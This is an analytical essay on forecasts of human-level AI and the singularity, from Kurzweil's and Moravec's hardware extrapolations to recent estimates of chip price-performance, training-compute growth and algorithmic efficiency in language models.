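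His chart had a $1,000 computer reaching 10¹⁶ in 2025. He moved this up to about 2020 by assuming that people would use chips specialised for repetitive calculations and borrow idle computers over the internet, although the $1,000 does not cover the borrowed computers. He expected the software to take "about a decade longer", which puts human-level AI at the end of the 2020s, in line with the 2029 date he had given in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

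No calculation supports the decade Kurzweil allows for software. His hardware date was 2019 in the 1999 book, about 2023 on the 2001 curve and about 2020 in 2005, while his date for human-level AI stayed at 2029. The implied software lag therefore went from ten years to about six, then to about nine.

Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on a calculation. He estimated that in the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ computations a second, his figure for ten billion human brains. A world spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add a billion times the capacity of all human intelligence every year. He thought machines would match the capacity of all human intelligence in the early 2030s, but he did not consider this change profound enough to call the singularity. The date therefore depends on his choice of a billion as the threshold. With a threshold of a million, the singularity would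 come about seven years earlier on his 2001 curve.

Kurzweil's two dates are for different events. As quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has said repeatedly that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He predicts that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. The 2045 prediction is mainly about the singularity in the sense of acceleration. Someone could accept the earlier date and reject the later one. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept both.

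Kurzweil's 16-year gap between human-level machines and the singularity is odd if one takes the intelligence explosion seriously. Yudkowsky's loop ran from human-level machines to infinity in four years, and Solomonoff's took 11 years from the point where machines equalled the computer scientists. Kurzweil wrote that a computer with human intelligence would "necessarily soar past it", but his hardware curve has no bend in 2029, when a vast new supply of machine researchers should start working on the chips.

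| Forecast | What arrives, and when | Main reasoning | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, probably by 2000 | Better understanding of the brain, of thought, or both | Date passed, no such machine |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | "Infinity point" in about 2036 | Computing cost halves every four years, then machines join the research | Date ahead |
| Moravec, 1988 | Brain-equivalent hardware for $10 million before 2010, for $1,000 by 2030 | Retina scaled up by neuron count | Supercomputer came by 2004; later date ahead |
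| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030 | Hardware trend | Range still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity in 2021 | Computers speed up their own design | Date passed; reasoning withdrawn in 1998 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Brain-equivalent home computers before 2030 | Retina scaled up by volume | Date ahead |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 in 2019, human-level AI in 2029 | Accelerating returns in computing | 2019 passed, 2029 ahead |
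| Kurzweil, 2005 | Hardware in about 2020, human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 | Hardware curve, a decade for software, then a billionfold threshold | 2020 passed, the rest ahead |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 2029 and 2045 again | As in 2005 | Both ahead |

### Do operations per second measure intelligence?

In 2001 Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He thought the most practical way to scan the brain in enough detail to copy it was to send billions of blood-cell-sized robots through its capillaries. He expected this to be possible by 2030, a year after his date for the AI itself. He also considered other routes, such as training and evolving neural networks, but scanning could hardly meet his date, even without what the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later called the "complexity brake" on understanding the brain.

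Yudkowsky's objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* applies to every forecast of this kind. He argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first. Researchers who know more need less computing power, possibly less than the brain uses. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do things in parallel that a fast chip could do in sequence, often with fewer operations.

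Chess gives some idea of how much the computing power a task requires can change. Moravec used it to check his brain estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power Moravec attributed to a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. He had no separate evidence for that efficiency, so almost any result could have confirmed the estimate. Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one and concluded that modern software could have won with about a fiftieth of the computing power. If the same were true of human-level AI, better software would bring the date forward by more than eight years at 18 months per doubling.

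Felten took a different lesson from chess in another post for Princeton CITP. Chess programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the software both grew exponentially. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, anywhere on the scale. If intelligence in general behaves like this, each doubling of hardware raises it by a fixed amount.

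The fixed gain in capability from each doubling of computation weakens Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity more than his 2029 date for human-level AI. Capability that rises in a straight line still passes the human level, as it did in chess. But a billionfold increase in computation is only about 30 doublings, and 30 fixed gains are far less than a billionfold increase in intelligence. Kurzweil's threshold for the singularity treats the two increases as the same.

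Moravec used the history of AI to argue that hardware mattered most. In 1998 he wrote that the typical AI program had run at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, because researchers moved to cheaper machines as fast as computers improved, and that the field had made little progress in that time. Then the available power began to double every year, reaching 500 million instructions a second by 1998, and programs started to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

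In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Hanson asked whether this meant one could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest. It's a good question because Moravec's history can't separate the effect of faster machines from that of thirty years of accumulated ideas. Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of AI, argued more carefully in his comments on Yudkowsky's post that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so forecasters should put most effort into the input that changes most. That is a reason to watch hardware closely, but it doesn't establish how much hardware is enough.

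### Chips and everything else

Kurzweil's law is supposed to cover all of technology. In 2001 he wrote that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, doubted that computing was typical of technology. He reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and republished the review in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026). His copy of the book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to come by steamship, although by 2005 anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes.

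Quiggin thought this was the general pattern. People who spent their lives around computers saw unprecedented progress, while progress in most other technology had become very slow. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and often travelled more slowly. Nothing from the previous few decades of biotechnology compared with penicillin or the Pill, and much of what people called nanotechnology was ordinary electronics with very small parts.

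Kurzweil also had charts for other fields, including DNA sequencing, data transmission and the size of the smallest components. They are good evidence for those fields, but nearly all of them measure information or miniaturisation. Medicine uses DNA sequencing, but sequencing can become much cheaper and more common without people living much longer. Felten wrote that health improves slowly, more like his savings account than like Moore's law.

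Kurzweil's answer to economists was that productivity statistics miss much of the progress because they undercount improvements in quality. He gave the examples of new cars, which are safer and more reliable than old ones, and free search engines, which hardly count at all. He cited an estimate by the economists Mark Bils and Peter Klenow that the quality of existing goods had been improving by 1.5% a year, against the 0.5% that official statisticians allowed for. He also thought productivity was just reaching the steep part of its curve, since its annual growth had risen from 1.6% before 1994 to 2.4% and was still rising.

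The point about quality is reasonable, but it doesn't reconcile the law with the productivity figures. If the figures missed one percentage point of growth every year, they would be too low but would still show any acceleration. The error would have to keep growing to hide it. The steep part of the curve also did not come, as growth in American labour productivity fell back after 2005 and averaged about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

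Kurzweil also answered that new technology would make the old limits irrelevant. Nanotechnology would let people make physical goods almost as cheaply as software. As Quiggin put it, slow cars would not matter to people who could upload their minds and travel at the speed of light. This may be true, but Kurzweil would then have to give up the claim that progress is already accelerating everywhere. Acceleration outside computing would depend on advanced AI and nanotechnology, so it could not be evidence that they are coming. Quiggin's objection therefore weakens the forecast for 2045, when all of life is supposed to change, more than the forecast for 2029, which requires only better computers.

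He also had a doubt about the computers. In 2005 the chip industry's plans extended two or three generations ahead, enough for perhaps a hundredfold increase in power, or about seven doublings. By Kurzweil's own figures, a personal computer needed to become about ten million times more powerful to match the brain, which is 23 doublings.

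## Hardware and spending as the driver of progress

A forecaster can reject Kurzweil's dates and still think that hardware sets the pace of AI. The best-known argument for this is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more and more computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

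Computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add expert knowledge. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and a simple method that can use it overtakes the one built on expert knowledge. In chess, researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game lost to a machine that searched enormous numbers of moves. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

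The history of neural networks fits Sutton's account well. These programs are made of many simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers by 1986, and in 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used one to read handwritten postcodes. Most of the field preferred other methods until 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a much larger network of LeCun's type for about six days on two graphics cards meant for video games, and entered it in a contest to name the objects in photographs. With five guesses per photograph, the network failed on 15% of them, against 26% for the runner-up. The central method was more than 20 years old, but besides better hardware the team had 1.2 million labelled photographs and several new training tricks.

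Cheaper computation may also help researchers find such tricks. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, pointed out that faster machines let researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. If so, some apparent progress in software is due to hardware. But he noted that large clusters of machines are useful only once somebody has written software that lets them work on the same network.

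In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton claimed that methods which use more computation eventually outperform others. He didn't predict when this would happen or estimate how much computation any task needs, and he took his examples from fields where it had already happened.

### Three trends called Moore's law

People use the name "Moore's law" for three trends that now run at very different speeds. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and by this measure it is still on schedule. The H100, the main AI chip that NVIDIA launched in 2022, had 80 billion transistors. PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025) lists its 2024 successor at 208 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) puts the next generation, announced in January 2026, at 336 billion. The count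 has roughly quadrupled in four years.

But buyers are also getting more silicon. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that NVIDIA's chips had grown close to the largest size that factories can print, so in 2024 the company began selling two joined pieces of silicon as one chip. Each half of the 208-billion-transistor chip has only 30% more transistors than the H100. The extra silicon is also expensive. Hutcheson (2025), who championed Moore's Law for more than 40 years, writes in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that it is now dead as a law about cost, because the price of a given area of silicon is rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it.

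Price-performance has nevertheless kept improving, because designers have made better use of the transistors. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 NVIDIA data-centre chips released from 2007 to 2025. Speed on 16-bit numbers, a short format that suits AI, doubled every 1.43 years. Prices rose 15% a year, but speed per dollar still rose 41% a year, which amounts to about nine doublings in 18 years. That is two more than Quiggin could see in the industry's plans in 2005. Some of the gain came from one-off changes. NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and circuits for multiplying tables of numbers in 2017, which together made the chips about ten times faster.

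NVIDIA has advertised a thousandfold gain in eight years, but that figure compares 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that numbers can't keep getting shorter; only two more halvings would take them from four bits to one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that chip speed per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 36% to 66%. Its estimate corrects for the length of the numbers the chips process and gives more weight to chips that sell more. Growth was only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then speed per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. The doubling time over the whole period was 1.7 years, whereas Kurzweil's curve had it down to about 11 months by 2025. All these figures use peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if its memory can supply data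 fast enough. The rate at which NVIDIA's chips can move data to and from memory has grown by only 23% a year.

The third trend is growth in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase if it continued for ten years |
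|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on NVIDIA's main AI chip, 2022–2026 | 1.4× | 1.9 years | 36× |
| Speed per dollar, NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 1.41× | 2.0 years | 30× |
| Speed per dollar, all AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 54× |
| Training compute of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 10 million× |

### Better chips, more money, longer runs

Training compute can grow much faster than chips improve because companies can also buy more chips and run them for longer:

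training compute = money spent on chips × speed per dollar × length of the training run

The yearly growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. If compute grows fivefold in a year and speed per dollar grows 1.49-fold, better chips supply ln 1.49 / ln 5, or 25%, of the growth, and this share stays the same over any period if the trends continue. Shares calculated from ordinary percentages change with the length of the period. In this example, better chips would appear to supply 0.49 of an increase of 4, or 12%, over one year, but only 5% over two.

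Epoch AI also found that the length of the largest training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing the total growth in training compute by the growth in chip speed per dollar and the growth in run length gives the growth in spending on chips.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More speed per dollar | 1.49 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Longer training runs | 1.40 | 0.34 | 21% |
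| More money spent on chips | 2.40 | 0.87 | 54% |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.61 | 100% |

Longer runs also cost more, since training a model for twice as long takes twice as much chip time. The cost of a run has therefore grown about 3.4-fold a year (2.40 × 1.40), close to Epoch's own figure of 3.5. About three quarters of the growth in training compute has come from companies spending more, and about a quarter from getting more compute per dollar.

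These shares are rough. The figures for compute and run length start in 2020 and the price figures in 2023, and Epoch's range for speed per dollar puts the share of better chips between 19% and 31%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also acknowledges that there is little data on the training of the leading closed models since early 2025. But another Epoch AI breakdown, which starts in 2018 and uses the number and speed of chips instead of money, gives similar shares. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold, for shares of roughly 40%, 27% and 33%. Faster chips also cost more, so part of the 27% came from higher spending too.

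Sutton gave the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for the bitter lesson. His lesson about methods applies whether computation grows because chips get cheaper or because companies spend more. The difference matters for a forecast, because chip prices have been falling for decades, whereas spending on a single training run can't grow 3.4-fold a year for very long. The two trends are also connected, since companies might never have paid for such large runs if chips had not become so cheap, and their spending may in turn make chips cheaper.

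### Do prices fall with time or with production?

Forecasters who extend a price trend to a future year assume that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, which is Moore's law applied to cost. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed a different rule in 1936, in which cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

Moore: cost = a × e^(−gt)

Wright: cost = b × X^(−w)

Here t is time, X is cumulative production, and a, b, g and w are constants estimated from data. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage, perhaps 20%, whether it takes one year or ten. If Wright's law holds, the present boom in AI spending is making computation cheaper sooner than it would otherwise be, and a slump would slow the fall in cost. Under Moore's law, cost depends only on time, so neither a boom nor a slump would affect it.

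Wright's and Moore's formulas are hard to tell apart because production often grows exponentially. If X grows at a steady rate h, Wright's formula turns into Moore's, with g equal to w × h. Falling costs can also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The best evidence comes from the Second World War, when the American government ordered aircraft, ships and weapons because it needed them, not because they had become cheap. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer attributed the fall in the cost of these products about equally to production experience and to the passage of time.

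AI chips fit neither law closely over a short period. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, yet speed per dollar barely changed. Prices also include NVIDIA's profit margin, which can stay high while chips are scarce.

The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law has mattered little for forecasting. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six such laws on the cost and production records of 62 technologies. They tested each law with hindcasts, giving it only the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's close behind. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that, on a logarithmic scale, the square root of the error grows by about 2.5% a year, so the error grows roughly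 with the square of the horizon. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that the two laws performed similarly because when one predicts too high a cost, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how wrong Moore-type forecasts usually are. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper, including transistors, DNA sequencing, solar panels, polyester and beer. From every possible past date, they projected the average yearly change over the previous five years up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

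They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, in which each year's cost is last year's cost plus an average change plus a random shock. As in Roodman's model of world output, a shock carries over into later years, so errors pile up:

expected (error / K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the size of a typical yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster uses, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term inside the bracket comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows faster as the forecast extends further ahead but shrinks with more data.

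In their records, transistor prices fell by about 39% a year, or 0.50 on a natural log scale, with a K of 0.24. With these numbers, the formula gives the typical error for a forecaster who has all 37 yearly changes and for one who has only five.

| Years ahead | Price error, 37 changes | In years of progress | Price error, 5 changes | In years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 0.5 | 1.5× | 0.7 |
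| 5 | 1.8× | 1.2 | 2.9× | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.4× | 1.8 | 6.4× | 3.7 |
| 20 | 3.9× | 2.7 | 30× | 6.8 |

With a long record, a forecaster could predict when transistors would reach a given price 20 years ahead and typically be wrong by about three years. Farmer and Lafond found that good years tend to follow good years, which makes the true errors somewhat larger, by about a sixth for transistors. Even so, this is far better than most long-range forecasts, which supports extending hardware trends, as Moravec and Kurzweil did. Today's AI trends are closer to the five-change columns, since Epoch's price series covers only three years and its figure for training compute covers about six.

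Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The 13 technologies they dropped included nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They reported that leaving out various parts of the data made little difference to their results, and that sudden breaks in trend do occur but are too small and too rare to make the forecasts unreliable. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a later test of the method on computer chips. Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014, and every count up to 2018 fell within the range they forecast.

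### How long can training compute keep growing?

No comparable hindcast supports extending the fivefold annual growth in training compute, and run length is likely to be the first source of that growth to reach its limit. A company that starts a very long run is committed to the chips and methods it started with, so a rival that starts later with better ones can finish first with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that the largest runs will reach that length in about May 2027 (range August 2025 to September 2029). If run length stops growing and no other source makes up the difference, growth in training compute will fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

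Developers could make up for this with more chips, which need more electricity. A study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, quoted by Human Progress, found that the power use and hardware cost of the leading machines both doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. On that trend, the largest machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, enough for about nine million American homes, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Even a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so known construction plans give some warning of a slowdown. In November 2026 the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a 2.5-fold increase in 14 months, whereas training compute growing fivefold a year would increase 6.5-fold in the same time. A developer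 could close the gap for a while by giving one model a larger share of a site or by training it at several sites at once.

Chip supply is tight but still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that the previous year's shortages were in fast memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor, not in the processors themselves. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, wrote that chipmakers could not build capacity fast enough and that factory equipment might soon run short. Yet the chip company Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped in Google's AI chips between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Across the industry, the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. The largest training runs are growing faster, so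 they take a rising share of the world's supply.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how long the leading AI companies could keep expanding their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the industry.

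Even with better chips, quadrupling the industry's computing power every year would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double annually. The biggest cloud companies were raising their investment by about 70% a year, and the industry's total was already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. After seven more doublings, it would exceed the world's current output. Epoch thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy, so the continued rise in compute would depend on the economic acceleration it is supposed to bring about.

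Reaching the limit would not stop progress, because companies could keep buying new chips with a constant budget. But if spending and the length of training runs both stopped growing, training compute would rise only as fast as speed per dollar. At 49% a year, a thousandfold increase would take 17 years instead of a little over four. If Wright's law holds, it would take longer still, because prices would also fall more slowly if production grew more slowly. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress would slow by 2030 for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate if AI speeds up AI research.

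## Software and algorithms as the driver of progress

Faster computers are of little use without better programs, and for years the main objection to Kurzweil's dates was that programs hardly improve. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, complained in his 2000 essay *One Half a Manifesto* that software had grown slower and more bloated as processors got faster. Large programs were also brittle, so one small error could crash a whole system. If Lanier was right, a computer with the power of a human brain would still be limited by bad software.

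Kurzweil's usual counterexample was speech recognition. In *The Singularity Is Near* he compared a $5,000 program from 1985, which recognized 1,000 words and required a pause after each, with a $50 program from 2000, which recognized 100,000 words and could handle continuous speech. But personal computers had become hundreds of times faster over those 15 years, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the software.

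Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a stronger case against Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, or a way to duplicate brains or create something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these by 2045. They called the obstacle to understanding the brain the "complexity brake". They wrote, in a passage reprinted in *The Complexity Brake*, that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the deeper they go into a natural system. A computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that the brain was getting harder to understand as researchers learned more. They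 also had little hope of building a mind from scratch, because the AI programs of the time failed outside their own narrow fields.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain can't be that complicated, because its design has to fit in the human genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, perhaps half of which describe the brain. So the brain must follow a fairly short set of instructions, repeated many times, and experience supplies the rest. This is a good answer to the idea that every structure is a separate puzzle, but it doesn't show how long people will need to find a set of instructions that works.

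He also gave a better example of software progress, from a report by the US president's science advisers. A production planning problem that would have taken a 1988 computer 82 years to solve could be solved in about a minute in 2003, 43 million times faster. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms accounted for the other factor of 43,000.

### What trained models did to the argument

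Large language models, the approach that has worked best since 2011, are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers built them without brain scans or a theory of the mind. The developers don't program in the models' knowledge, and can't fully explain how the finished network uses it.

This badly weakens the complexity brake as a forecast. Neuroscience may well get harder as it advances, but AI developers made progress largely without it. The models are also far less narrow than the AI of 2011, since a single model can write a program, translate a letter and answer a chemistry question. Kurzweil was closer on the principle than on the method. He described the brain as roughly a short program plus a vast amount of learning, and the code that trains a model is tiny compared with the network it produces. But he expected the main ideas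 to come from studying the brain in increasing detail, and they mostly didn't.

Lanier's complaint still applies to ordinary software, including much of the software around AI models. It applies less to the neural networks themselves, because nobody writes them line by line and they are more likely to give a wrong answer than to crash. None of this shows how fast software improves, which researchers have since tried to measure.

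### Measuring software in units of compute

The usual method is to pick a score on some test, find the least compute that anyone needed to reach it in one year, find the same figure for a later year, and divide:

efficiency gain = compute needed in the earlier year / compute needed in the later year

In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 developers could train a network to the same accuracy with 44 times less compute. Training efficiency therefore grew about 1.7-fold a year, doubling about every 15 months.

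Hardware was getting cheaper in the meantime. At the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for NVIDIA's chips, a dollar bought about 11 times as much computation in 2019 as in 2012. The two gains multiply, because each operation in 2019 also did the work of 44 operations in 2012, so a dollar went nearly 490 times as far. Researchers call the product effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

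In 2019, AlexNet's budget would have bought 11 times its original training compute and about 490 times its effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, as used for the shares of chips and spending above, software accounted for 61% of this gain and hardware for 39%.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) is the best-known early comparison. It covered fields as different as chess, factoring large numbers and simulating physics, and found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Kurzweil's planning problem favors algorithms more than is typical, since on a logarithmic scale it gained about one and a half times as much from them as from hardware. Still, Grace's results are hard to reconcile with Lanier's picture, because algorithms for well-defined problems had been improving for decades, even if word processors had not.

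### How fast language models become more efficient

The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They fitted an equation to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The requirement therefore fell nearly threefold a year, and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Developers increased raw training compute by much more, about ten-million-fold, so Ho and colleagues concluded that better software had mattered less than more compute.

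The estimate is well known but uncertain. A recalculation with more data put the rate anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The equation also assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this assumption "clearly false" and acknowledges that, as the researcher Parker Whitfill argued, true progress might have been up to nine times slower.

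Long comparisons have another difficulty, which is that tests wear out. GPT-2, a model from 2019, would score zero on today's hard mathematics problems, while recent models get nearly everything right on the tests of 2019. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

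score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have scores on several of the benchmarks, even models with no benchmark in common can be placed on the same scale, much as tennis players who never meet can be ranked through common opponents.

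Next they related capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the software. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so on these figures software alone would account for roughly half of the increase.

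The estimate of software progress depends almost entirely on k. If extra compute adds little to capability, software must account for more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues could estimate k only from families of models that share a training recipe, and they had enough data for just three, all generations of Meta's Llama. Two of these implied four- or fivefold progress a year, and the third about twentyfold. The full range of estimates runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

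The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. With so few models, such lines can be badly wrong. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute, which implies progress of more than 200-million-fold a year.

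The table converts these rates into time for a developer whose training compute grows only because chips improve. Better chips alone would take 17 years to increase that compute a thousandfold.

| Estimate | Software gain per year | Range | Years to 1,000 times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 4.6 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | 3.2 (1.6 to 17) |
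| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 2.6 (1.6 to 6.3) |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.3) |

The last column assumes that software improves at the same rate whether or not compute is growing. If so, software would make up for most of a slowdown in spending on any of the central estimates, but there is now good reason to doubt the assumption.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablations, experiments that remove one component from a system to see how much worse it performs. They tested a small transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. They replaced its modern parts with older ones, such as an older method of encoding each word's position in the text, and measured how much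 more compute it then needed to reach the same performance.

Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing older LSTM networks with transformers, gave 21.7, but the changes together delivered only 7.9. The team then multiplied this by figures from other papers for improvements it had not tested: 2 for networks that use only some of their parts for each word, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting up text. The total was about 76, which leaves a gap of almost 300-fold to explain.

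So they tested whether the gains depend on size. They trained a range of LSTMs, modern transformers and old-style transformers, with between about 1.6 million and 29 million adjustable connections, and fitted a curve to the best results of each type:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The loss measures how badly a network predicts text, 1.9 is the loss that no network could avoid, and C is the training compute. α was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so each increase in compute helped transformers more. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 of the minimum loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Old-style transformers had an α of 0.089, so the many refinements since 2017 hardly changed α.

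A second change, in how developers balance model size against the amount of training text, also mattered more at large scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times more text. In 2022 a Google DeepMind team showed that model size and text should grow about equally, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from the published formulas, not from an experiment.

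They then extended their curves to the compute that a notable model used in 2023, about 10²² operations.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 5.86 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 1.31 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 8.12 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study by a factor of 6.5, and the two changes make up about 72% of that larger gain.

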